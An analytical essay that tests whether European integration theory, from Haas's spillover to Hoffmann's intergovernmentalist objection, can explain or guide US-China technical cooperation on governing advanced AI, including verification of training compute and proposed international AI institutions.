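# Limits of transferring European integration theory to global governance of advanced AI

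## How Western Europe integrated and the theory drawn from it

European integration is the process in which a group of Western European states, six at the start in 1951, gave growing powers to the common institutions that became the European Union. Political scientists who watched its first decade developed a theory that cooperation on a limited technical task tends to grow, because the task turns out to depend on other tasks and because participants come to want more cooperation. Some proposals for governing advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems, with the chips, data centres and research behind them) rest on a similar expectation. Governments would start with something modest, such as common testing standards, and real authority would follow. Few of these proposals mention the theory, and some of their writers may never have read it. Whether the expectation is reasonable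 depends a good deal on how the mechanism worked in Western Europe, where scholars first described it.

### From coal and steel to a common market

By 1950 France had fought Germany three times in eighty years, and West German industry was recovering. Jean Monnet, the leading French economic planner, wanted above all to end the antagonism between the two countries. According to *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues 2005), he chose to do this indirectly, by integrating their coal and steel industries, which any future war would require. Ruggie and colleagues add that collaboration had a more mundane appeal, because both industries were in decline and it might ease the painful adjustments governments faced anyway.

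In May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced the plan to pool coal and steel. In the European Union's published text, he said that pooling would change the fate of regions that had long made munitions and had suffered most from them. He said Europe would be built through practical achievements that created "a de facto solidarity". A new High Authority would take decisions binding on France, Germany and any other member. Its tasks included modernising production and supplying coal and steel to all members' markets on identical terms (CVCE, 1997). Schuman called the plan the first concrete foundation of a European federation.

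France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951. The treaty abolished customs duties, subsidies and restrictive practices in the coal and steel trade among the six. The Community's High Authority, with Monnet as its first president, enforced the rules on prices and competition. Its members took no instructions from their home governments, and their decisions bound those governments.

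Political scientists use the term delegation when states hand decisions to a common body. In pooling, governments keep the decisions but make them jointly, without a national veto, for example by letting a majority of ministers outvote the rest. A state may accept one and refuse the other, but it loses some control either way.

A committee of the six governments, led by the Belgian foreign minister Paul-Henri Spaak, then drew up a plan for a general common market. The plan, which appeared in English in the ECSC High Authority's *The Brussels Report* (1956), tied the pace of all the other measures to the gradual removal of customs duties. Treaty drafting began in Brussels in June 1956. In March 1957, six years after starting with two industries, the same six states signed the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community and extended integration to the whole economy. They signed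 a treaty for a European Atomic Energy Community at the same time.

### Mitrany's idea and what Haas did to it

The idea that practical cooperation could bring peace was older than the Coal and Steel Community. David Mitrany, a political theorist writing in Britain during the Second World War, proposed that states give specialised tasks to expert international agencies. His theory is called functionalism. Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas who revised his teacher's theory around 1970 and again some thirty years later, summarises Mitrany's model in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002). Experts cooperate across borders on a growing set of common problems, and the people who benefit shift their loyalty to the arrangements that help them, which makes further cooperation easier. Eventually, in this model, these loyalties outweigh loyalties to national governments, and a new political order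 emerges.

Mitrany did not tie any of this to a region. Each agency's task would determine its form, so the agency for shipping might have quite different members from the agency for disease control. He also left little room for politics, because he expected experts to solve problems and the public's gratitude to build support for the agencies.

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, kept the gradual mechanism but restored the role of politics. Haas (1958), in *The Uniting of Europe*, took the Coal and Steel Community as his case study. The resulting theory, neofunctionalism, describes steelmakers, trade unions, political parties and ambitious officials who all pursue their own advantage. According to Ruggie and colleagues, Haas based cooperation on interests within states that compete and collude, and that common officials can sometimes reconcile. A trade union needs no attachment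 to Europe to support the common institutions. It supports them if it expects to gain from them, and it may revise its view of what it wants after some years of dealing with them.

Haas defined political integration as a process in which political actors in several countries are "persuaded to shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities" to a new centre. The process ends in a new political community on top of the existing states. Niemann and Schmitter (2009) point out in *Neofunctionalism* that Leon Lindberg, the theory's other main early author, gave a more cautious definition that left out loyalties and set no end point. His version is much easier to satisfy. A German steelmaker who used to take his complaints about prices to Bonn and now takes them to the High Authority in Luxembourg has shifted his expectations and activities, whether or not his loyalty to Germany has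 changed.

All this presupposes pluralism, a political order in which organised groups can press their interests independently of the government. According to Rosamond (2005), in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, Haas expected pluralist societies to be more likely to integrate than others, and he rejected the view that modern societies think about security all the time. In a 1953 article, Haas had written that a democratic and pluralistic society "is not keyed to external dangers on a full-time basis". If it were, the government would have a single national interest to defend, and the steelmakers and unions would have much less room to pursue their own interests.

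### How spillover works

Haas called the spread of integration "spillover". The term covers the spread from one task to related tasks and the rise to higher levels of common authority. He used it for both the advance of integration and the force that drove it, which has caused confusion ever since. Later writers distinguished functional, political and cultivated spillover.

Functional spillover arises because one task depends on another. In Lindberg's definition, governments act to reach a goal, then find that they can secure it only by taking further actions, which create the need for still more. The Coal and Steel Community is the usual example.

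A steel mill in Lorraine, in eastern France, might buy coal from the Ruhr in Germany. The treaty removes the duty on the coal, but if the railways charge more to carry it across the border than to carry it the same distance inside Germany, the French mill is still at a disadvantage. The common market in coal then has little practical effect until the six governments agree on common freight rules. Niemann and Schmitter also use transport as an example, arguing that integration in coal and steel would not have been viable without a common transport policy.

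Suppose the governments then settle the freight rates. A French firm that makes machine tools can now buy steel on the same terms as its German competitor, but it still pays a tariff when it sells its machines in Germany, so it cannot compete there on equal terms. If the governments removed only the tariff on machine tools, they would face the same complaint from the makers of tractors and of everything else that contains steel. It is simpler to remove the tariffs together. Once they do, each country's separate duties on goods from outside become a problem, because importers will bring their goods in through whichever member charges least. So the six need a common external tariff and someone to administer it, and integration that began with coal now extends to a common market with a common trade policy.

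Haas believed he saw this happening. He wrote that integration of one sector "begets its own impetus toward extension to the entire economy", even where no group demanded it. He reported that civil servants in the Coal and Steel Community constantly had to harmonise their national policies to keep the integrated sectors working, and did so without any particular commitment to the European idea.

The chain was less tidy in the 1950s than it is in textbooks. Governments can tolerate high freight rates for a long time, and the price of moving coal did not oblige six parliaments to ratify the Treaty of Rome. Niemann and Schmitter accept this point in their revised version of the theory, where functional pressure has an effect only if the people in charge find it compelling. That is more likely when they care a great deal about the original goal and when the link to the next task is strong. Schmitter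 also concedes that these interdependencies took longer to have an effect than he and his colleagues had expected. The order of events from 1951 to 1957 fits functional spillover well, but it would also fit six governments that wanted a common market for reasons of their own.

Political spillover concerns people's demands. A French steel association used to lobby ministers in Paris. Now that the High Authority polices prices, the association sends someone to Luxembourg, where he meets his counterparts from the other five countries and finds that they share several complaints. They form a joint body. If its members gain from the arrangement, they will ask for more of it and press their own governments to agree. Haas mainly studied such groups, along with political parties and trade unions. Lindberg studied civil servants. The Economic Community brought thousands of national officials into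 regular contact in working groups and committees, and he expected them to get used to looking for a common solution before a national one. Later authors called this *engrenage*, the French word for the meshing of gears.

The results fell short here too. Schmitter later found that organising across borders had been harder than the theory implied, and very uneven between sectors and classes.

Cultivated spillover comes from the common institutions' own staff. Haas observed that governments bargaining without help tend to settle on whatever the least willing of them will accept. With a good mediator, they may split the difference or, better still, sometimes upgrade their common interests, as he put it. In that case the mediator assembles a package in which each government gives way on one subject and gains on another, so that none feels bullied. For example, an early bargain in the Economic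 Community gave German industry open markets and French farmers a common agricultural policy. Officials have a motive to look for such packages because each one tends to enlarge their mandate.

This form of spillover appeals most to people who design institutions, because it suggests that a capable secretariat can shape its own future. The evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. Rosamond notes that the idea takes up less space in the early books than later accounts imply. Schmitter, looking back over fifty years, judged that the European Commission (the High Authority's counterpart in the Economic Community) had played the activist role only sporadically. Much depended on who was president and how much support he had from the most important member states.

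### When integration stops or goes backwards

In 1958 Haas thought spillover was more or less automatic, and he expected a political community in Europe before the end of the twelve-year transition set by the Treaty of Rome. Events at first fit this expectation, as the six cut the duties on trade among themselves faster than the treaty required. Then in 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his ministers from the Community's meetings and paralysed it for months. This "empty chair" crisis also ended the planned move to majority voting, which would have been a large step in pooling sovereignty.

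The theory did not account for leaders like de Gaulle. Schmitter (1970), in *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration*, tried to revise it to include them, drawing on his research into Latin American schemes. He distinguished scope, the range of issues that states decide jointly, from level, the authority that the common institutions have over those issues, which Haas had tended to treat as one. From time to time a crisis makes governments reconsider both, and they can increase or reduce either one. Stumpf (2010), in *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s*, lists the seven strategies that follow. The hypothetical examples below show what each might have meant for the High Authority.

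| Strategy | Range of tasks | Common authority | What it might have meant for coal and steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Grows | Grows | The High Authority takes over transport and gains stronger powers |
| Spill-around | Grows | Stays the same | Governments set up a separate transport body in which each keeps a veto |
| Build-up | Stays the same | Grows | The High Authority can set coal output alone, but receives no new industry |
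| Retrench | Shrinks | Grows | Steel returns to the governments, while control over coal tightens |
| Muddle-about | Grows, in discussion | Shrinks | Officials debate energy and wages, while ministers take back decisions on prices |
| Spillback | Shrinks | Shrinks | Steel returns to the governments and the High Authority only advises on coal |
| Encapsulation | Barely changes | Barely changes | The High Authority goes on running coal and steel, with minor repairs |

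Writers often use these terms more loosely than the table does. Spillback commonly means any retreat in which common institutions lose tasks, authority or both, and spillover often means any advance. By Schmitter's strict test, even the founding of the Economic Community is a doubtful example of spillover. The range of common tasks grew greatly in 1957, but the Treaty of Rome left most final decisions to national ministers, acting on the Commission's proposals, whereas the High Authority had taken many decisions itself.

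Encapsulation is the outcome that matters most for anyone who hopes to repeat the European experience. Schmitter calls it the normal result when states cooperate to solve a common problem. They create an organisation that provides a service, and it continues to do so without taking on new tasks or altering its members' sovereignty. Hundreds of these organisations exist, perhaps thousands. On Schmitter's account, spillover happens only in exceptional circumstances.

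Schmitter's explanation implies that a technical body that does its job well may stay exactly as it is, so its success is poor evidence that it will grow. In his account, governments reconsider an arrangement when it disappoints them, and members who are content see no reason to change anything. He names four common sources of disappointment. Members may doubt that they are getting a fair share of the benefits. They may find that they cannot keep one issue separate from related ones, which is the old functional pressure. The outside world may interfere. And because closer contact gives members better information about their partners, they may come to envy how well the partners are doing. Mild dissatisfaction over shares can push members to give the institutions new tasks or the means to redistribute, while strong dissatisfaction makes them pull back.

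### The conditions behind the European case

Scholars of integration divide what governments do into low and high politics. Low politics is welfare and administration, such as tariffs or technical standards, where a government that loses on one point can make up the loss elsewhere. High politics is what governments regard as vital to the state, chiefly defence, foreign policy and survival. Stanley Hoffmann, the theory's best-known early critic, argued that integration would stop short of high politics. Schmitter did not rule out integration there, but he thought most international organisations "likely to get encapsulated long before they reach such sensitive issues".

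Coal and steel were ordinary commercial goods, but they were also the materials of war. Monnet got six governments to manage them as commercial goods, though his aim was to address their military importance. His success owed something to ingenuity and a good deal to circumstances that the early neofunctionalists hardly noticed because they never varied. Schmitter later listed some of them. All the members were democracies, and their citizens could organise freely at home and across borders. The benefits of integration were spread among the members and shifted over time, so no country lost on every issue. Another international organisation handled the region's external security, which in practice meant American protection through NATO. Scholars call such features background conditions because, according to the theory, they must be in place before spillover can work. Haas himself came to doubt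 that other regions would follow the European pattern.

The theory also explains little about how a first institution comes into being. Schmitter describes his own model as a very poor predictor of the start of integration and of its early rounds. Integration in Europe began with a decision about war and peace, made at the top by governments that had a powerful ally behind them. The steelmakers, committees and package deals played their part later.

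The United States and China, which lead in advanced AI, are rivals. Only one is a pluralist democracy, no outside power protects both, and each treats AI as a matter of national security. A plan that starts with technical cooperation between them and relies on authority growing from it would lack most of the conditions the six had in 1951. It is unclear whether spillover can work between such powers at all, or whether their cooperation would, like most cooperation, produce a useful body that never addresses the dangerous questions.

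## The case for starting with technical cooperation

Most people who want governments to begin with technical work on AI know that the United States and China distrust each other. Their case is that distrust still leaves some jobs both governments want done, and that doing those jobs changes what they can agree on next. As a set of premises, it runs like this:

1. Rivals share some technical needs. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants an AI system to help a terrorist make a pathogen, and both need ways to find out whether a system could.
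2. Meeting those needs creates habits and expert networks. Engineers and officials who work out a common test meet often, learn whom to ring, and get used to looking for a joint answer.
3. Success exposes linked needs. Common tests achieve little if nobody reports what goes wrong after release, so the testers ask for incident reporting. Reports achieve little if nobody can check them, so the demand moves on to verification.
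4. Authority follows. Once governments can check one another's claims, they can agree on common limits, for example on training the most dangerous systems, and they need a body to administer them.

Haas would have recognised the habits and networks as political spillover, and the linked needs as functional spillover. But the full argument is a reconstruction, and writers on AI tend to hold only parts of it. *Moving beyond competition*, a 2024 study by Turobov, Coyle and Harding for the AI & Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO) at Cambridge, comes closest. It recommends that governments start in areas such as farming and health care, where early successes would build trust, working relationships and frameworks for "increasingly challenging areas". This is Haas's mechanism in outline, though the study cites neither him nor Mitrany.

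Others reason from different starting points. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), a Brookings Institution commentary, takes the internet as its model. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) does turn to theories of international relations, and recommends those about power, interests, ideas and non-state actors.

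### What rivals have reason to share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research rivals could share without hurting themselves. They name four dangers. Joint work might advance AI capabilities, including harmful ones. It might help the rival more than oneself. It might reveal other sensitive information, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. And a hostile partner might use its access to do damage. They then consider four areas of research in light of these dangers.

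| Area | Example of joint work | What makes it acceptable | What might put a government off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Ways to prove how much computing power a training run used | It confirms claims already made and uncovers little that is new | Details of hardware may leak, or a partner may plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | It writes down what both sides already know | States and companies may bend a standard to their own advantage |
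| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | It spreads the cost and makes a partner's progress easier to see | The same machines can serve harmful projects |
| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack | Each country can use the other's results | The tests may reveal secrets or help a rival improve its models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation. This reverses the more intuitive order, in which governments begin with common tests and leave verification until they know each other better. A test for dangerous abilities has to elicit a model's best possible performance, and the techniques for doing so can also improve the model. For example, asking a model to think step by step reveals its abilities in a test and also makes the product better.

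Verification can be much narrower. The paper compares it to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The aircraft may carry only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knows in advance roughly what the other will see.

The ranking reflects the authors' judgement of the dangers, and they leave the benefits for others to study. The benefits matter because cooperation can be easy in areas where little depends on it. For example, governments can jointly research ways to measure computing power without agreeing to let anyone into their data centres.

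American and Chinese researchers already cooperate to some extent on AI safety. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and has remained so since, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The two governments have done much less. They held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

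Turobov and colleagues look for common ground in areas further from the AI frontier: agriculture, education, environmental monitoring, health care and cybersecurity. They argue that everyone benefits from cooperation in these areas and that security worries are small. Their examples are practical, such as software that saves trucking companies 15% of their fuel. They include cybersecurity because all countries are vulnerable to attack, but it is an odd fit, since they also quote NATO's position that a cyberattack can trigger the alliance's mutual defence clause.

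### From one task to the next

If the United States and China agreed on what counts as an AI incident, officials could for the first time compare a diagnostic system's failure in a Shanghai hospital with a similar one in Ohio. But each government has reasons to hide embarrassing failures, so the shared definition would soon create demand for a way to check whether the other side was reporting everything.

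The two governments might then pay for research on audits whose results an outsider can verify. If that goes well, the same teams could work on confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model. The governments could then at least negotiate a limit on training runs, which neither would have signed while it could not detect cheating by the other.

Reports need checking, much as the common market in coal needed common freight rates. The link from checking reports to agreeing on limits is weaker, because being able to check a limit removes one objection to it but gives nobody a reason to want it.

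Bucknall and colleagues say that arms control was helped by the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the Soviet Union and the United States worked together on ways to check nuclear tests. The experiment did help bring a treaty limiting those tests into force. But the two countries carried it out in 1988, fourteen years after signing the treaty, so they already wanted the limit before they worked together on verifying it.

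The AIxGEO route depends almost entirely on trust, meaning what the participants learn to expect of one another. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) recommends projects such as AI for flood prediction or literacy, which would build "trust and habits of cooperation" for harder subjects later. These projects create no functional pressure to limit the training of dangerous models, because a flood forecast works equally well with or without such limits.

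Kerry and colleagues describe a case in which cooperation on AI spread from one group of countries to others. In 2016 Japan, then chairing the G7 group of rich democracies, proposed a study of AI to the members' digital ministers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a larger group of mostly rich countries, took up the work. In 2019 it adopted recommendations on AI ethics. Eventually 44 countries supported them, and the G20 group of major economies used them for its own declaration.

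In 2023, again under a Japanese presidency, the G7 issued a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. By early 2025, another 49 governments had joined a group that supports the code. By then the OECD had also designed a procedure for companies to report how they follow the code, and it was working on incident reporting. Many of the same experts had advised several of these bodies, as one would expect from the premise about networks.

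This is good evidence that technical work on AI can lead to more technical work. The expansion is closer to what Schmitter calls spill-around than to spillover, because the range of tasks grew while companies and governments stayed free to ignore the results. It also happened mainly among allies, with China involved only through the G20.

### How much authority would follow

Some early proposals for AI institutions would have given them real powers. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sketched four possible bodies a few months before the first government summit on AI safety. The team worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities.

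"International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposes four bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement about opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. This may be hard, the paper argues, because there is little research on the risks of advanced AI and governments might politicise the work. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, but setting standards is slow and states would need a reason to join. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems, but might also spread dangerous ones. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power, though companies might refuse it access to their models.

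Ho and colleagues offered these as separate models and did not predict that one would grow into another, but their account of monitoring does suggest a progression. At the least intrusive level, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. At the next level, an international body checks whether national regulators do their job, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. At the most intrusive level, inspectors visit large data centres, an approach partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ho and colleagues warned that agreement gets harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

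*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new bodies, claims more directly that soft arrangements can lead to stricter ones. According to the review, one function of forums such as the G7 and the OECD is to help states start negotiating institutions with "more stringent regimes". If those negotiations stall, the forums can still set informal standards of behaviour.

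Kerry and colleagues want the process to lead to a network of networks rather than a central authority, with governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers working in many overlapping groups. If one group gets stuck, others carry on, and duplicated efforts serve as experiments. Kerry and colleagues cite the internet as proof that this can last, since a loose collection of organisations sets its technical rules without a central governing body. When they wrote, the UN Secretary-General and the founders of OpenAI had called for a global regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and colleagues call attempts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to such a varied and fast-moving technology.

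The comparison with internet governance holds better for some tasks than others. An internet company that ignores the common addressing rules cuts itself off from its customers, so companies largely comply without outside enforcement. Common formats for incident reports might work the same way. A limit on training would not, because a developer that secretly broke it could gain an advantage over everyone who complied. Kerry and colleagues themselves note that AI raises a much broader set of policy questions than the internet's technical rules do.

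Turobov and colleagues also prefer many centres to one, and the arrangement they propose resembles Mitrany's more than Haas's. The forum with the most experience in a field would lead, and others would adapt its work to their own conditions. For example, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) might lead on agriculture, and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) on medical diagnosis.

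Critics object that nobody could enforce such rules. Advocates of starting with technical cooperation reply that training and peer pressure enforce them, because a country without qualified staff cannot carry out complex safety checks, however severe the penalty. This is a fair answer for countries that lack the means to comply. But the United States and China have the staff, so if either broke a limit on advanced AI, it would be by choice.

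### Steps that pay for themselves

One version of the argument does not require trust, and it should appeal even to realists, the scholars who expect each state to look after its own power and security. Governments only need to find each step worthwhile in itself. They do not have to believe in a common future, or even know that a further step exists.

Bucknall and colleagues give four reasons why a rival might accept a step of this kind:

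- Some risks are beyond any one country, such as criminals who move money across borders in cryptocurrency. China and the United States have agreed to work together against this.
- A leader may give a technology away because it is safer if the rival has it too. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.
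- Rivals may want to avoid frightening each other by accident, which was a purpose of the Open Skies flights.
- Some projects cost too much for one country, as the International Space Station did for both the United States and Russia.

Self-interest can also lead states to adopt a standard they did not write. Ho and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Many non-member countries follow its rules because they think doing so is in their interest.

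For the mechanism to work without trust, each step must also make the next more attractive. Suppose, for example, that a limit on training is worth 10 to each of two governments if both comply, but a government that complies while the other cheats loses 30. If neither can check what the other is doing, each might put the chance that the other will cheat at one in two. The expected value of signing is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so each government refuses.

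Now suppose that joint research has produced a reliable way to measure the computing power used in training. Cheating would carry a high risk of discovery, so the government now puts the chance that its rival will cheat at one in ten. The expected result becomes 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, and the government signs, even though it likes its rival no better than before. With these figures, the limit is worth signing whenever the chance of cheating is below one in four.

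This seems to be the most defensible form of the case, and it explains why verification deserves an early place in the sequence. But it gives up the momentum that helped make Haas's theory attractive. If each step must be worthwhile on its own, earlier successes create no pressure to take the next step, and cooperation stops at the first step that isn't worthwhile. Schmitter's encapsulation would then be a normal result of sensible decisions by governments. The figures also leave out relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. A government that cares about relative gains may refuse a step that benefits both sides.

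### Common wording and common authority

AIxGEO supports its case with *Moving beyond competition*, a study of 714 official documents published between 2016 and March 2024. Turobov and colleagues gathered 363 from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 63 from the United Nations. They used ChatGPT to help identify themes, reviewed the results by hand, and mapped which organisations shared which themes. They concluded that the four bodies' approaches complement one another more than they conflict.

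*Pragmatic pluralism* added 327 documents from the African Union, ASEAN, APEC and the G20. All four forums shared ten themes, including education, climate policy, gender equality and international cooperation. Turobov and colleagues counted a forum as sharing a theme if it mentioned the theme at least eight times. They call the resulting pattern functional equivalence, meaning that different rules can serve the same purpose.

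In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) combines the two collections, which total 1,041 documents, and gives transparency as an example of convergence. APEC wants officials to keep the final say over decisions that AI informs, while ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense locally, and the G20 relies on common principles. He argues that all four let people examine, contest and correct an AI system's decisions, and that this convergence should outlast negotiated deals because the forums reached it separately while facing similar problems.

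An obvious criticism is that similar wording does not transfer authority. A forum can mention gender equality eight times without its members pooling or delegating any decisions, and the G20's AI principles are explicitly non-binding. The equivalence is also partly inferred from texts. A rule that people must know when AI affects a decision does not by itself let them overturn that decision.

The choice of documents matters too, because they come from international organisations, most of which exist to promote cooperation, and the collection excludes American and Chinese defence plans. NATO is the main exception, and its documents refer to "the most intense technological race". Even among the other forums, Turobov and colleagues found one disagreement they consider impossible to settle in a single framework. The African Union and ASEAN treat data as a national resource to protect, while APEC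 and the G20 want it to flow across borders.

The forums also converged somewhat less independently than Turobov suggests. AIxGEO itself says that the G20 took its principles from the OECD's. This weakens the claim about durability, but it helps answer the criticism by supporting the argument that a common vocabulary makes later agreements easier to reach. The G20 did not have to draft principles from scratch, because many of its members had already accepted the OECD's.

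Robert Keohane argued in the 1980s that international institutions are useful because they make bargaining easier. His theory is also often called functionalist, but it does not predict that authority will move to a new centre.

Several writers on AI governance also think that technical cooperation can make later cooperation easier. Kerry and colleagues believe that the common understanding built up in OECD expert groups and similar bodies helped the G7 and others agree faster and more coherently. Ho and colleagues hoped that a scientific commission would create a "common language" for later work, and that international standards would make later frameworks easier to negotiate. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a common definition of an AI incident could let countries connect their separate monitoring systems.

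The reply is right that negotiators lose months over definitions and cannot link two databases that count different things. But its best evidence comes from the G7, whose members already wanted similar rules. Kerry and colleagues accept that the chances of deep cooperation between the United States and China in bodies such as the UN are limited.

Building a common vocabulary can also take a long time. One critic quoted in *International AI Institutions* observes that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the climate panel. The vocabulary may also have fewer regular users than the number of documents suggests. Tallberg and colleagues report that international organisations launched 166 initiatives on AI governance between 2015 and 2021, more than national authorities did. Yet according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025),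 only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant international work.

Easier bargaining helps governments that want an agreement but find it hard to write. Better definitions will not help when a government does not want its rival to know what its best systems can do.

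## The objection that states will not trade away security

Stanley Hoffmann published the best-known reply to Haas, *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966), a few months after de Gaulle's boycott ended. He granted that integration worked for trade and, up to a point, for farming, but denied that it would spread to defence and foreign policy, however well it worked. Scholars later called this view intergovernmentalism. It holds that national governments control integration and stop it where their vital interests begin. This objection is awkward for anyone who hopes that common AI tests will grow into common control of AI, because Hoffmann accepted the early successes and still expected integration to stop.

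### Two logics

Hoffmann described two competing logics. In the logic of integration, which Monnet had set going and Haas had analysed, spillover eventually leaves each government too entangled to act alone. The logic of diversity starts from the differences among the six member states in their pasts, their domestic troubles and their aims abroad. These differences matter little when ministers set the duty on refrigerators, but a great deal when they try to write a common policy towards Moscow or Washington.

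Hoffmann thought the period made these differences harder to overcome. In earlier centuries, conquest or the fear of it had merged small units into large ones. Nuclear weapons had made conquest too dangerous, so the strongest motive for merging had faded. Because the Cold War was worldwide, each of the six also had interests outside Europe that its neighbours did not share. A state that could not defend or enrich itself alone could still get help by far less drastic means than merging with others.

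The two logics treat ambiguity in opposite ways. The Schuman Plan appealed both to people who wanted a European federation and to people who only wanted peace with Germany, and nobody had to say which group was right. Hoffmann compared the method to a blender. Each member puts in its own ingredient hoping that its taste will prevail, and accepts losing on some points as long as it gains overall.

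The same vagueness is alarming on a vital matter. Suppose a treaty creates a common army but leaves open who may order French troops out of France. A French minister cannot leave that question for later, since he may learn the answer in the middle of a war. Hoffmann argued that in such matters governments prefer certainty, or at least uncertainty they control themselves, to the uncontrolled uncertainty of a common body. In his words, "nobody wants to be fooled". The members could cut tariffs without agreeing on what Europe was for. Farm policy already raised that question, and he thought they could not settle defence, foreign policy or the admission of new members without answering it.

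He added that trouble could also spread from high politics back into welfare. The farm negotiations of 1965 partly support this. Van Middelaar (2008) writes in *Spanning the River* that the Germans, Italians and Dutch were unwilling to give France what it wanted without getting something in return, partly because they remembered de Gaulle's veto on British membership two years earlier.

### Why small gains do not pay for a vital loss

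To illustrate the point about losses with invented numbers, suppose a government can join a series of twenty tariff bargains. In each it has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 8. The expected value of one bargain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, so the series is worth 56. The government will probably lose about eight times, but it has a roughly 94% chance of finishing ahead and can't lose more than 8 in any one bargain. It should join, and it need not read every clause with suspicion.

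Now suppose it considers one bargain over defence, with a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 1,000. The expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the bargain is a bad one even though it is far more likely to go well than any of the tariff deals. It would be worth joining only if the chance of disaster were below about 1%. A good record would offer little reassurance, because the first few such bargains would very likely succeed even though a government that entered ten would have a 40% chance of at least one disaster.

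In an expected-value calculation, a large enough gain can always outweigh a possible loss. If the partners offered a gain of 53 instead of 10, the expected value would turn positive. Hoffmann made the stronger claim that no gain on lesser issues compensates for a loss on a vital one. This is somewhat plausible, because a state that can no longer defend itself may not survive to benefit from its tariff deals. He compared the method to Russian roulette, which is fine "only as long as the gun is filled with blanks".

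The objection also applies to package deals. If no gain on milk prices can compensate a state for losing control over its army, even a skilled secretariat cannot put together a deal that trades one for the other.

### Success makes governments more watchful

Monnet's approach assumed that common institutions could take over national sovereignty bit by bit, like eating an artichoke leaf by leaf. Hoffmann pointed out that an artichoke has a heart, meaning that sovereignty has a core, and that governments know this. They watch integration more carefully as it approaches that core.

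Haas's supporters answered that governments would be trapped. By the time they noticed what was happening, their farmers and manufacturers would be gaining too much for anyone to stop it. Hoffmann replied that this would happen only under rather special conditions, and he saw no reason to expect them all to be met. Ministers would always have to put the interests of farmers above what they considered essential to the nation. Common officials would need either a monopoly of expertise or problems that expertise could solve. Package deals would have to work in every dispute.

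Hoffmann went further and argued that success causes the difficulty. Economic integration made the six member states richer, which raised the question of what to do with the wealth, and a method for supplying means cannot determine ends. He pictured swimmers who leave the shore so easily that they soon reach the deepest water, tired and without having agreed where they are going. Haas expected cooperation on one task to make the next easier, but Hoffmann thought the next would be harder if it lay closer to the core.

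Large states also gain least from the method. Welfare takes up more of a small state's politics than high politics does. Luxembourg had little independent foreign policy to lose, and common rules protected it because it had little weight in ordinary bargaining among governments. France had a nuclear force and a world role, and it already did well in such bargaining. Hoffmann compared the common officials dealing with such powers to Jonahs trying to turn whales into jellyfish. If he was right, enthusiasm among small states is poor evidence of what large ones will do.

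### The army France proposed and then rejected

Two French refusals give the objection much of its force. In October 1950, during the Korean War and amid growing pressure to rearm West Germany, the French prime minister René Pleven proposed a European army that would include German soldiers. Six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. By summer 1954, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had ratified it, and Italy was waiting to see what France would do.

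On 30 August the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to put the treaty aside. The vote was on a procedural motion that in effect rejected the plan, according to *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty*, an account by the Luxembourg research centre CVCE. *FINAL VOTE*, a report of the debate in New Zealand's newspaper archive Papers Past, quotes the veteran politician Édouard Herriot as warning that the Community would be "the end of France".

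Fear for sovereignty was only one reason French deputies rejected the European Defence Community. The Gaullists and the Communists, who agreed on little else, both opposed the loss of national control, but many deputies objected to German rearmament in any form, nine years after the war. The historian Mourlon-Druol adds that the plan had changed since 1950. The Germans had negotiated away the clauses that discriminated against them, so the proposed army was less French than Pleven had promised. The danger also seemed smaller after Stalin died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea stopped that July.

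After French deputies rejected the treaty, West Germany rearmed anyway as a member of NATO, and Mourlon-Druol notes that it gained much more this way than the treaty would have given it. The deputies' choice looks odd in light of this outcome, because they kept control of their own army but lost most of their control over Germany's. They may not have foreseen this, but Hoffmann's theory would suggest a preference for national control even when it has disadvantages.

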